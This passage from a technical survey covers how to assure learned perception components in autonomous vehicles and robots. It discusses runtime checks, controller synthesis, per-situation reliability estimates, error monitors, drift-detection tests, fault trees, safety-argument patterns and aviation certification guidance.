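the share of the worst possible cost that misses would cause. Its vertical axis is the actual cost as a fraction of the worst possible one. Each threshold is then a straight line from f on the left to m on the right. A falls from 10% to 2%, B rises from 2% to 10%, and they cross in the middle, where about 1% of images show a hazard. The designer doesn't need the exact hazard frequency, only whether it is above or below 1%.

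A car that could identify its surroundings could switch thresholds as it drove. If half of its images came from each setting, using A everywhere would cost 0.148 per image, using B everywhere 0.274, and switching 0.112. But the car may misidentify its setting. Using B outside the school adds 0.324 to the cost per image, while using A on the motorway adds only 0.072, so the car should switch to B only when the estimated probability that it is on the motorway is at least 82%. This assumes that m and f are the same in both places, which is doubtful if children are harder to detect than the things that appear on motorways.

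### Letting run-time checks guide a controller

People often cannot agree on how bad a miss is, but they can still discard any option that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest. The options that remain are called Pareto-optimal.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in DeepDECS, a method for designing the software that acts on a neural network's answers. In its running example, a robot moves between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. A network predicts whether they are on a collision course, and a controller decides whether the robot waits or drives on. The robot must finish without a collision at least 90% of the time, and among controllers that meet this requirement, the designers want few collisions and short journeys.

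1. The designers choose checks that are fast enough to run during operation. One check passes if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%. Another passes if small changes to the input provably cannot alter the answer, using the certified networks of Leino and colleagues.
2. They run the network and the checks on a test set, and count right and wrong answers separately for each combination of check results.
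3. They put the resulting error rates into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. It represents the robot, the other machine and the controller.
4. A search program looks for controllers that meet the requirement and are Pareto-optimal.

In service, the robot repeats the checks on every input, and the controller uses their results together with the prediction.

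In the example, 28,843 of the 49,000 test cases pass the confidence check. The model uses an assumed probability of 0.25 that a machine near the robot is on a collision course. Together with the published counts, this probability lets us calculate how reliable each answer is.

| Network's prediction | Confidence check | Chance that the robot is on a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Passed | 82% |
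| Collision | Failed | 46% |
| No collision | Failed | 9.6% |
| No collision | Passed | 1.8% |

(The paper's own worked example divides the counts differently from its formula, and its probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. The figures here follow the formula.)

The model also gives times of about 10 units for the trip, 5 for each wait and 2.6 for a collision. If driving on while on a collision course counts as a collision, four simple rules for the controller give these results.

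| When the robot waits | Chance of a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 10.5 |
| After a predicted collision that passes the check | 13.1% | 10.8 |
| After any predicted collision | 2.8% | 12.3 |
| After anything except a "no collision" that passes the check | 1.2% | 14.0 |

Only the last two meet the 90% requirement. A controller without the check could also reach 1.2% by waiting after every predicted collision and after a random 83% of the other predictions, but the trip would take 22.6 units instead of 14.0. The check is useful because it identifies which predictions of no collision the robot should doubt.

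Neither of the last two rules is better in every respect, so the operator can choose between them during operation, perhaps using the slower rule only when people are nearby. This partly meets the call in the survey for a way to defer trade-offs to run time, though the designers still have to calculate the options in advance.

Calinescu and colleagues call such controllers correct by construction, but the guarantee applies only to the Markov chain. In the chain, the situation and the network's error each time the robot looks again are independent of those before. If the network misjudges a slow forklift, it may well do so again after the wait, and waiting will then help less than the model predicts. In the model, extra checks can never make the best available controller worse, but each one doubles the number of groups into which the designers have to divide the test cases.

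The error rates also have to stay the same in service. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates them separately for each environmental condition before putting them into a Markov chain. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes SADEEPDECS, which detects distribution shift, retrains the network and then calculates a new controller. As after any retraining, the system has to measure the new network's errors before it can rely on the new controller.

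### Shadow mode and estimates for each situation

Developers can collect evidence from real roads before anything depends on the component. In shadow mode, the component runs in ordinary cars and records its outputs, but the cars don't use them.

Someone still has to establish the correct answers. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad explain why this is difficult for a monitor that can make a car brake. If the monitor lets the car continue, later recordings often show whether it should have intervened. If it brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise to judge whether the braking was necessary. Shadow mode avoids much of this problem because the monitor's alarms don't change what the car does.

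Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to turn such records into estimates. Their method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and gives the component a contract. The contract's assumptions are beliefs about which situation the car is in. Its guarantees are estimates of how reliably the component works in each situation. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the calculation is

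estimate = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)  and  uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2),

where a is the reliability assumed before any data, normally 0.5. CUBICS also combines the estimates into an overall figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates approached the true failure rates. A second test used 10,000 annotated street images in place of shadow-mode records and measured how often an object detector found the people in them.

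| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure doesn't show how the model performs in fog. Only 22 people were in fog, so the true share the model finds there could be from about 10% to 44%, and the range is wider if several of them were in the same photograph. Even so, the whole range is well below 65%, which is enough reason to restrict use in fog or collect more data there.

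Herd and colleagues also argue that pooling all the images makes the overall figure look too certain, because their own method gives the same 65.3% with 21 times the uncertainty. This argument is less convincing. Each situation starts with the same two units of prior weight, so dividing the data among k situations multiplies the average uncertainty by about k even if the detector works equally well in all of them. Five kinds of weather and three times of day would account for a factor of about 15. If the images are a random sample of use, the ordinary margin of error on the pooled figure, about 0.6 percentage points, is sound. CUBICS adds estimates for single situations, which matter most when the mix of situations changes.

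The car may be unsure which situation it is in. If it assigns 80% to rain and 20% to dry weather, CUBICS records a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. This pulls the two estimated failure rates toward each other, and more data doesn't correct the error. Suppose the true failure rates are 9% in rain and 1% in dry weather, the two conditions are equally common, and the car is always 80% sure and right 80% of the time. The estimates then settle at 6.4% and 3.6%, while their stated uncertainty keeps shrinking. The researchers found a similar effect when they deliberately labelled clear-day results as snow or fog.

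They acknowledge other limits of CUBICS. All misses count equally, whether the person is in front of the car or far away. Old results never lose weight, so the estimates respond slowly if the detector gets worse. A realistic list of conditions produces so many combinations that most will contain hardly any data. In their test set, a truck appeared in fog at night only once, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates that the detector finds 33% of trucks in those conditions, a figure that comes mostly from the prior.

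### Logs that omit the type of failure

Many logs record that a component failed but not how. For a hazard alarm, such logs don't show whether it missed a hazard or gave a false alarm, and this omission affects more than the assessment of the failure's consequences.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an alarm is good, meaning that it raises a false alarm on 1 image in 2,000 and never misses a hazard. The other 10% is the chance that the alarm is bad, meaning that it raises a false alarm on 1 image in 1,000 and misses a hazard on another 1 in 1,000. The alarm then fails once in 2,000 images.

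| What the log says about the failure | Confidence that the alarm is good |
|---|---|
| Type not recorded | 97.8% |
| False alarm | 98.9% |
| Miss | 0% |

The incomplete log makes the assessor more confident, even though the failure may have been a miss, which would prove that the alarm is bad.

Salako and Muhammad show that conservative Bayesian inference does not prevent this. The method uses the least favourable prior, but keeps whatever probability model the assessor has chosen for the failures. If that model treats all failures alike, the inference does not account for the possibility that a good component would not have failed in this particular way.

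They calculate how much difference this makes for a classifier in an autonomous vehicle. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the classifier fails at most about once in ten billion classifications, and a long failure-free record raises the confidence in some looser bound to 95%. Then the classifier fails once, in one case after about 9 × 10^11 correct classifications. An assessor who records the type of error, and can show that neither type has a probability below some minimum, needs about 10^13 more correct classifications to get back to 95%. An assessor who ignores the type would calculate that roughly a thousandth of that number is enough. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two types together, no number of further successes is enough, because a good classifier might never make the type of error that occurred.

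The type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. If failures of unknown type occur, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types (for two failures, these are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each) and using the lowest. The result may well be too pessimistic to be useful, so it's better to store the sensor data around each failure and let analysts classify the failure afterwards. Salako and Muhammad's analysis assumes that those classifications are correct.

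### Monitors for single inputs

Estimates from logs come too late to stop the car from acting on a particular wrong answer. A monitor runs alongside the component and rejects answers that seem untrustworthy as they arise.

Many monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which test whether an input resembles the training data. A common type measures how far the input's activations in a late layer of the network are from those of the training images. Other types reject inputs for which the network's highest output score is low.

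A model can be right on an unusual input and wrong on an ordinary one. The sign classifier may correctly read a 50 sign lit by a purple sunset, even if its training data contains no purple sunsets, and misread an ordinary 30 sign. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes judging monitors by whether they reject a model's wrong answers, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection.

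In one example, brightening the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps reduced the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4% at the first step and to 37.9% at the last. It is unclear at which step the images leave the original distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

The main test used two networks and combined three standard image datasets with unfamiliar classes, image changes such as blur, and adversarial attacks, giving 54 scenarios. It simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known origin of each image. Even when the unusual images showed unfamiliar classes, on which the network is bound to be wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It did worse on blurred or otherwise altered images and on attacks.

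In service, the figure for unfamiliar classes would probably be far worse. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images, as theirs did on CIFAR-10, and every unfamiliar one. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch 94% of the errors if half of all images were unfamiliar, but only 14% if 1% were, because most errors would then occur on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The monitors ranked differently on detecting unusual inputs than on detecting errors, so a developer who relied on the usual benchmarks could pick the wrong monitor. Developers normally fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong (127 of 50,000 for one network in the study). Simply leaving these out raised the share of errors caught by one monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in wrongly rejected answers.

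Most of the monitors need a rejection threshold, and the comparison used the threshold that gave the best results on the test data. A developer cannot choose a threshold this way for threats that have not occurred yet. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies the choice of threshold. It also judges monitors by whether they reject the model's wrong answers, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is applied to camera-based aircraft landing, likewise describes out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

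A monitor that catches most errors can also reject many correct answers. Suppose the sign classifier misreads 100 of 10,000 images, and a monitor rejects 77 of these along with 2% of the correct answers. The error rate among the accepted answers falls from 1% to 0.24%, but 198 of the 275 rejected answers were correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does without an answer. It would be harmless enough to show the driver no speed limit for a moment, but not to brake hard.

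### Alarms for a rising error rate

Monitors check inputs one at a time. A statistical test is needed to decide whether the component as a whole has got worse, but repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If performance hasn't changed and a developer tests a fresh batch of images every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that the developer can run after every label. The test compares an upper bound on the error rate before deployment with a lower bound on the error rate in service, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously. The chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen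 δ.

One of the lower bounds they use is based on betting. In a simplified version, which tests whether the sign classifier's error rate exceeds 1%, the stake starts at 1. It is multiplied by 3 for each labelled image the classifier gets wrong and by 97/99 (about 0.98) for each one it gets right. At an error rate of 1%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1. By a theorem of Ville's, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely.

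If the error rate has been 3% from the start, the alarm takes about 260 labelled images on average. A rise to only 1.5% takes about 2,900 images to detect, even with the bets best suited to it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that the expected delay of its own method also shrinks as the rise in risk grows.

This test is slower to detect a rise in the error rate after a long period of good performance. During 1,000 images at an error rate of 1%, the stake typically falls to about a ten-thousandth of its starting value. If the error rate then rises to 3%, regaining that loss takes another 700 images. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore start a new test at every image and raise an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee because false alarms will eventually occur, although the first takes at least 1/δ images on average. To make that average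 at least 20,000 images, each test's stake has to reach 20,000 instead of 20, which raises the delay in detecting a 3% error rate to as much as 780 images.

Harmless changes do not set off the test's alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in errors under several kinds of distortion. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. In an experiment with photographs in fog, only the heaviest fog consistently set it off.

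When conditions drift, the guarantee covers the average error rate since monitoring began. If the classifier's error rate is 1% over the first 10,000 images and 3% after that, the average reaches 2% only after another 10,000 images. An assessor who cares about current performance should restart the test regularly or use the version that starts a new test at every image.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, look for changes in how surprising the correct answers are, given the model's predictions. They rank each new case against earlier ones by the size of the model's error. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely, and a bettor who tries to predict them cannot expect to win. WATCH adds two features to this older idea:

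- It adapts to mild changes in the mix of inputs by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. On slightly brightened photographs, the older test raised an alarm while WATCH did not. WATCH did so at the highest level of brightening, when only 30% of the images were left unchanged.
- A parallel test examines only the inputs. If both tests react, WATCH reports a change in the inputs too large to adapt to. If only the main test does, it reports a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. When both kinds of change happen together, it can report only the first.

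The researchers measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in that relation. The first two columns of figures are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for tests that allow one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, repeated alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, repeated alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
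| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the strict guarantee, WATCH is three to five times faster than the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. With the looser one, it is clearly faster only on the superconductor data. The Podkopaev and Ramdas test raises an alarm when there is good evidence that the risk exceeds a limit, while WATCH can raise one for a change that leaves the risk acceptable. A developer whose safety argument states a limit on risk therefore needs the slower test, and might use WATCH as an early warning. WATCH's guarantee also depends on a correct estimate of the change in the mix of inputs. Prinster and colleagues have since added a necessary condition that was missing from its general theorem, but the omission does not affect the experiments.

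All these tests need correct answers for at least some of the inputs in service. If the maker of the sign classifier labels 100 random images a day, each a week after it was taken, it will wait about ten days for 260 labels. Labelling only the images that drivers complain about would be less work, but the guarantee would no longer hold because those images are not a random sample.

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for reducing the number of labels needed. Another model guesses the correct answers for all the images, and the developer uses a small labelled sample to measure how far off the guesses are. Suppose the guesses imply that the classifier misreads 1.5% of all images. On the labelled sample they imply 1.2%, but the true rate is 2.0%. Adding the difference of 0.8 percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 2.3% for all images. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring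 of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this method to sequential tests and keeps the limit on false alarms. The reduction in labels depends on how accurate the guesses are. If the other model misreads the same worn signs as the classifier, only the labelled images reveal those errors, and the developer needs nearly as many labels as before.

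## Building the component evidence into a safety argument

A misread road sign leads to injury only if the car drives too fast because of it, the driver lets that happen, and another road user is in the way. The number of errors the sign classifier can be allowed to make therefore depends on the rest of the car and on the road. The assessor needs that number before deciding how much testing is enough.

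### From a tolerable accident rate to an error rate

Engineers usually work down from the accident to the component with two techniques. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of specialists goes through the data and commands that pass between the parts of a system, using guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to ask what could go wrong and what would follow. A fault tree then starts from one accident and traces it through logic gates to failures of single components. At an AND gate, all the events below have to happen, and at an OR gate any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when they are small, roughly add at an OR gate.

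Dong and colleagues applied both techniques to their simulated underwater vehicle. They began with properties its missions should have, such as the vehicle never coming too close to the equipment it inspects. One row of their HAZOP concerns the data the object detector sends to the path planner. The deviation is a wrong value, the cause is a misclassification, and the consequences include a collision with the equipment. The proposed remedies are acoustic guidance, a larger distance whenever the vehicle is unsure, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. They then linked the cause to the consequence through intermediate events, and this chain became one path in a fault tree for "loss of safe distance".

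The published tree contains no probabilities, and the study never derives a target for the classifier. Dong and colleagues wanted to base the tolerable risk on the safety record of the human divers and remote operators who do this work now, but suitable data may not exist, so they urge the industry to collect it. Other starting points include the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which weighs further reductions against their cost, and comparison with the lowest natural death rate of any population group.

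We can illustrate the missing arithmetic with the sign classifier. Suppose the car sets its speed from the limit it reads and checks each reading against a map. All figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Assumed figure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable injury crashes caused by a limit set too high | 1 per 100 million km | |
| Changes of speed limit | One every 2 km | At most 2 crashes per 100 million changes |
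| Driver fails to correct the speed, and a crash follows | 0.1 × 0.001 | Limit may be too high at 1 change in 5,000 (0.02%) |
| Part reserved for map errors where no sign is readable | 0.005% | 0.015% left for misread signs |
| Misreadings that the map check lets through | 5% | Classifier may err at 0.3% of changes |

About 1,000 random encounters with signs, without a dangerous error, would support this error-rate limit with 95% confidence. Without the map check, the limit would be 0.015% and the test would take 20,000 encounters. Only errors that leave the speed limit too high count here, including a missed sign that leaves an earlier, higher speed limit in force. Reading a 60 as a 30 could cause a rear-end crash, which needs a separate tree.

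The 5% is the figure most likely to be wrong. It must be the share of *misread* signs that the map check lets through, but an assessor might instead use the share of all signs for which the map is out of date. At roadworks, signs are often dirty and the map often shows the old speed limit, so the classifier and the map tend to fail in the same places. If half of all misreadings occur there and the map check misses them, the classifier's maximum allowed misreading rate falls to about 0.03% and the test needs 10,000 encounters.

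An average limit can also be too high. If all the misreadings occur near schools, where driving too fast might be ten times as likely to injure someone, an error rate of 0.3% causes ten times as many crashes as the tree allots to the classifier. The assessor can avoid this by giving such places their own branch and limit.

### An argument pattern for a learned component

The fault tree gives the component a target, and the safety argument has to show that the component meets it. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues provide a reusable pattern for this argument in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Its main claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. Test results or other verification evidence support this claim directly. The pattern also marks points where the assurer has to argue separately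 that the requirements, the description of the operating environment, the data, the model and the verification evidence are good enough.

The component claim is only one part of the argument for the system. The argument also includes claims that engineers have integrated the component safely, that somebody monitors it in operation, and that updates will not make it unsafe.

The safety case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make the reasoning between claims more explicit. Each step has a side-claim giving the reason why the evidence or sub-claims below are enough to establish the claim above. In an argument about a learned component, the assumption linking local evidence to a global claim belongs in a side-claim. The table fits evidence for the sign classifier into Picardi and colleagues' pattern and adds the side-claims the argument would need.

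| Local evidence | Place in the argument | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random encounters without a dangerous error | Verification evidence | The encounters are independent and come from the operational profile, and their labels are right |
| Error rates under noise around single photographs | Verification evidence | The noise resembles what cameras produce, and the weights match use |
| Proofs of stability around 500 photographs | Confidence in the model | The images in use lie inside the proven regions |
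| Explanations of 300 decisions | Confidence in the model | The explanations show what the model responds to, and readers would notice a bad rule |
| Trials with artificial fog and low light, alone and together | Confidence in the model | The artificial conditions resemble real ones, and no untested condition changes the result |
| A year of good results in Britain | Verification evidence for Ireland | Error rates within each slice are the same in Ireland |
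| Labelled images from cars in service | System claim about monitoring | The maker picks the images at random, and the labels arrive in time to act |

Writing out the side-claims this way shows that some are plainly false. Images in use almost never lie inside the regions proved around the 500 photographs, so those proofs cannot support the 0.3% limit. They can support a narrower claim, such as that slight sensor noise does not change the answer for those photographs. The side-claim for the random test is hard to satisfy, but the assessor can check most of it by examining how the testers chose the encounters.

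Picardi and colleagues give an example of evidence that needs more scrutiny than it appears to. A diagnostic component has to work on scans from British hospitals, which use four models of MRI machine. The evidence for completeness is that the training set contains scans from all four. A training set with only one scan from the fourth model would meet that description, but it would provide almost no evidence of the component's accuracy on scans from that model.

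They also recommend that a separate assurance team build the verification set, keep it from the developers, and look for rare and difficult cases. This protects against overfitting. However, the assessor also needs a random sample of cases from use, or a justified way to reweight the difficult cases, to compare an error rate with the target from the fault tree.

### Errors in combining the evidence

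A safety argument can overstate confidence by counting the same evidence twice. The sensor template by Bloomfield and colleagues has one branch for confidence from development and another for confidence from trials. The first may supply a prior belief, which the second updates. Suppose a trial result is ten times as likely if the component is good as if it is bad. The result raises confidence from 50% to 91%. If the developers already used that trial to justify a 91% prior, counting it again raises confidence to 99% without any new information. Noisy copies of photographs that the classifier has already read correctly create a similar problem, because they are not new encounters.

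**Treating successive frames as independent** can do as much damage in a fault tree as it does in a test like the earlier one, with 30 signs filmed in 100 frames each. If the classifier misreads 1% of frames and the car acts only when three frames agree, multiplying the error rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three are wrong. But if the errors come from the sign itself, for example because it is bent or faded, all three frames are wrong together and the chance stays near 1%.

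Dong and colleagues reduce this dependence by counting only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to classify. That suits a claim about first classifications, but the safety argument for a car that combines frames needs a claim about the final classification. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* warns that even with one entry per decision, the entries are at best approximately independent.

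Proving that a classifier is correct on some of its test photographs does not lower its measured error rate. Suppose it misreads 0.3% of the test photographs, and a verifier proves that its answer is correct and stable around 90% of all the test photographs. All the observed errors then lie in the remaining 10%, where the error rate is 3%, so the overall rate is still 10% of 3%, or 0.3%. Multiplying 10% by 0.3% to get 0.03% would be wrong, because 0.3% is the average over all the photographs, not the rate in the unproved 10%.

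### Recording doubts with Assurance 2.0

The last common error is to leave out a doubt that would defeat a step in the argument. Safety engineers question their arguments but often don't write the questions down. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby set out Assurance 2.0, an approach that makes these doubts, called defeaters, part of the argument. The 2021 templates use the same method.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a report that the classifier misreads electronic signs. It calls for a fix or a narrower claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that testers filmed every encounter in July. The classifier may still work well in winter, so this kind of defeater calls for more evidence.

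To find defeaters, assessors can study past failures, hold workshops with outside experts, or write a counter-case to argue against the claim. They then add each serious doubt to the diagram, next to the step it calls into question, with the claims and evidence they use to answer it. A doubt that nobody can answer stays visible to whoever decides whether to approve the system.

The templates also let an assessor attach a confidence to a claim and lower it to account for remaining doubts. Suppose a Bayesian calculation gives 95% confidence in the 0.3% limit if five side-claims all hold, and the assessor is 95% sure of each one. Because the five might fail in different circumstances, the doubts could add up to 25%. The assessor can then have at least 75% confidence that all five hold, but only 71% confidence in the limit is guaranteed. Bloomfield and colleagues expect many assessors to work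 without such figures in practice. These assessors reduce each doubt until they judge it insignificant and then leave the original confidence unchanged.

Some doubts in the templates have no good answer yet. One is that performance measures for learned components are hard to compare and combine, and the only remedy listed is further research. Another is the lack of validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability, for which the templates list more sophisticated models and further research. These two doubts cover much of the step from local evidence to a global claim.

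### What the standards ask for

Salako and Muhammad summarise the main standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. ISO 21448 covers risks that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a camera system cannot cope with low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to components that use AI and gives guidance on building convincing safety claims for them. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims about autonomous vehicles.

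None of these prescribes a single calculation for turning test results, proofs or explanations into a failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues describe UL 4600 as part of a wider trend towards standards that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them. A manufacturer can therefore follow the required process and still rely on a poor inference, unless a reviewer challenges the side-claims that support it.

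European aviation guidance comes closer to calling for the inference itself. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set an objective, LM-04, for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data its developers used. The objective does not prescribe a method, but applicants would typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis. Theoretical bounds can be too loose to use, as with the domain-adaptation bound. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, partly to find practical ways to meet the objective. For now, EASA intends to keep machine learning out of items at the two highest levels of criticality.

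Much of this guidance was still provisional in late 2026. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal would apply them to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) then published a third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until August, which adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving towards domain-specific requirements. The industry's own process standard was due in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

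EASA (2026) suggests that other authorities ask, among other things, whether the data are representative, how the applicant verified that the model generalises, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. These are the right questions about inferring global properties from local evidence, but each authority has to judge the answers.

The American regulator, the FAA, decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins deliberately chose a low-criticality function, in which the pilot makes the decision, so the case sets little precedent for a component that acts on its own.

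### The dispute over numbers

The classic objection to quantified safety arguments, which Butler and Finelli made about flight software, is that no feasible test can demonstrate the lowest failure rates. A second objection, which applies even to modest targets, is that an assessor can measure an error rate, but the 95% confidence in a side-claim is usually somebody's judgement, and using it in a calculation can make it look like a measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues, who do not oppose quantification, call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic".

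Dong and colleagues defend the use of probabilities because learned components will make some errors, so anyone making a claim about them has to state how many. They admit that their model's independence assumption is hard to justify in practice, but still consider the model useful. Their own Siemens example gives reason for caution, because its upper bound fell far below the test error. So do Salako and Muhammad's results on logs that omit the type of failure.

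The case for numbers is strongest where they expose an assumption. In the fault tree for the sign classifier, raising the share of misreadings that the map check misses from 5% to 50% makes the required test ten times as long. Someone arguing only in words would call the map an additional check in both cases, and a reviewer might never ask how often it fails together with the classifier. Numbers are hardest to justify when an assessor multiplies confidence levels based on judgment into a single figure for the whole argument. It is safer to report the measured error rate with its margin and list the unresolved doubts beside it, so that a reviewer can reject a side-claim without working out its effect on a combined figure.
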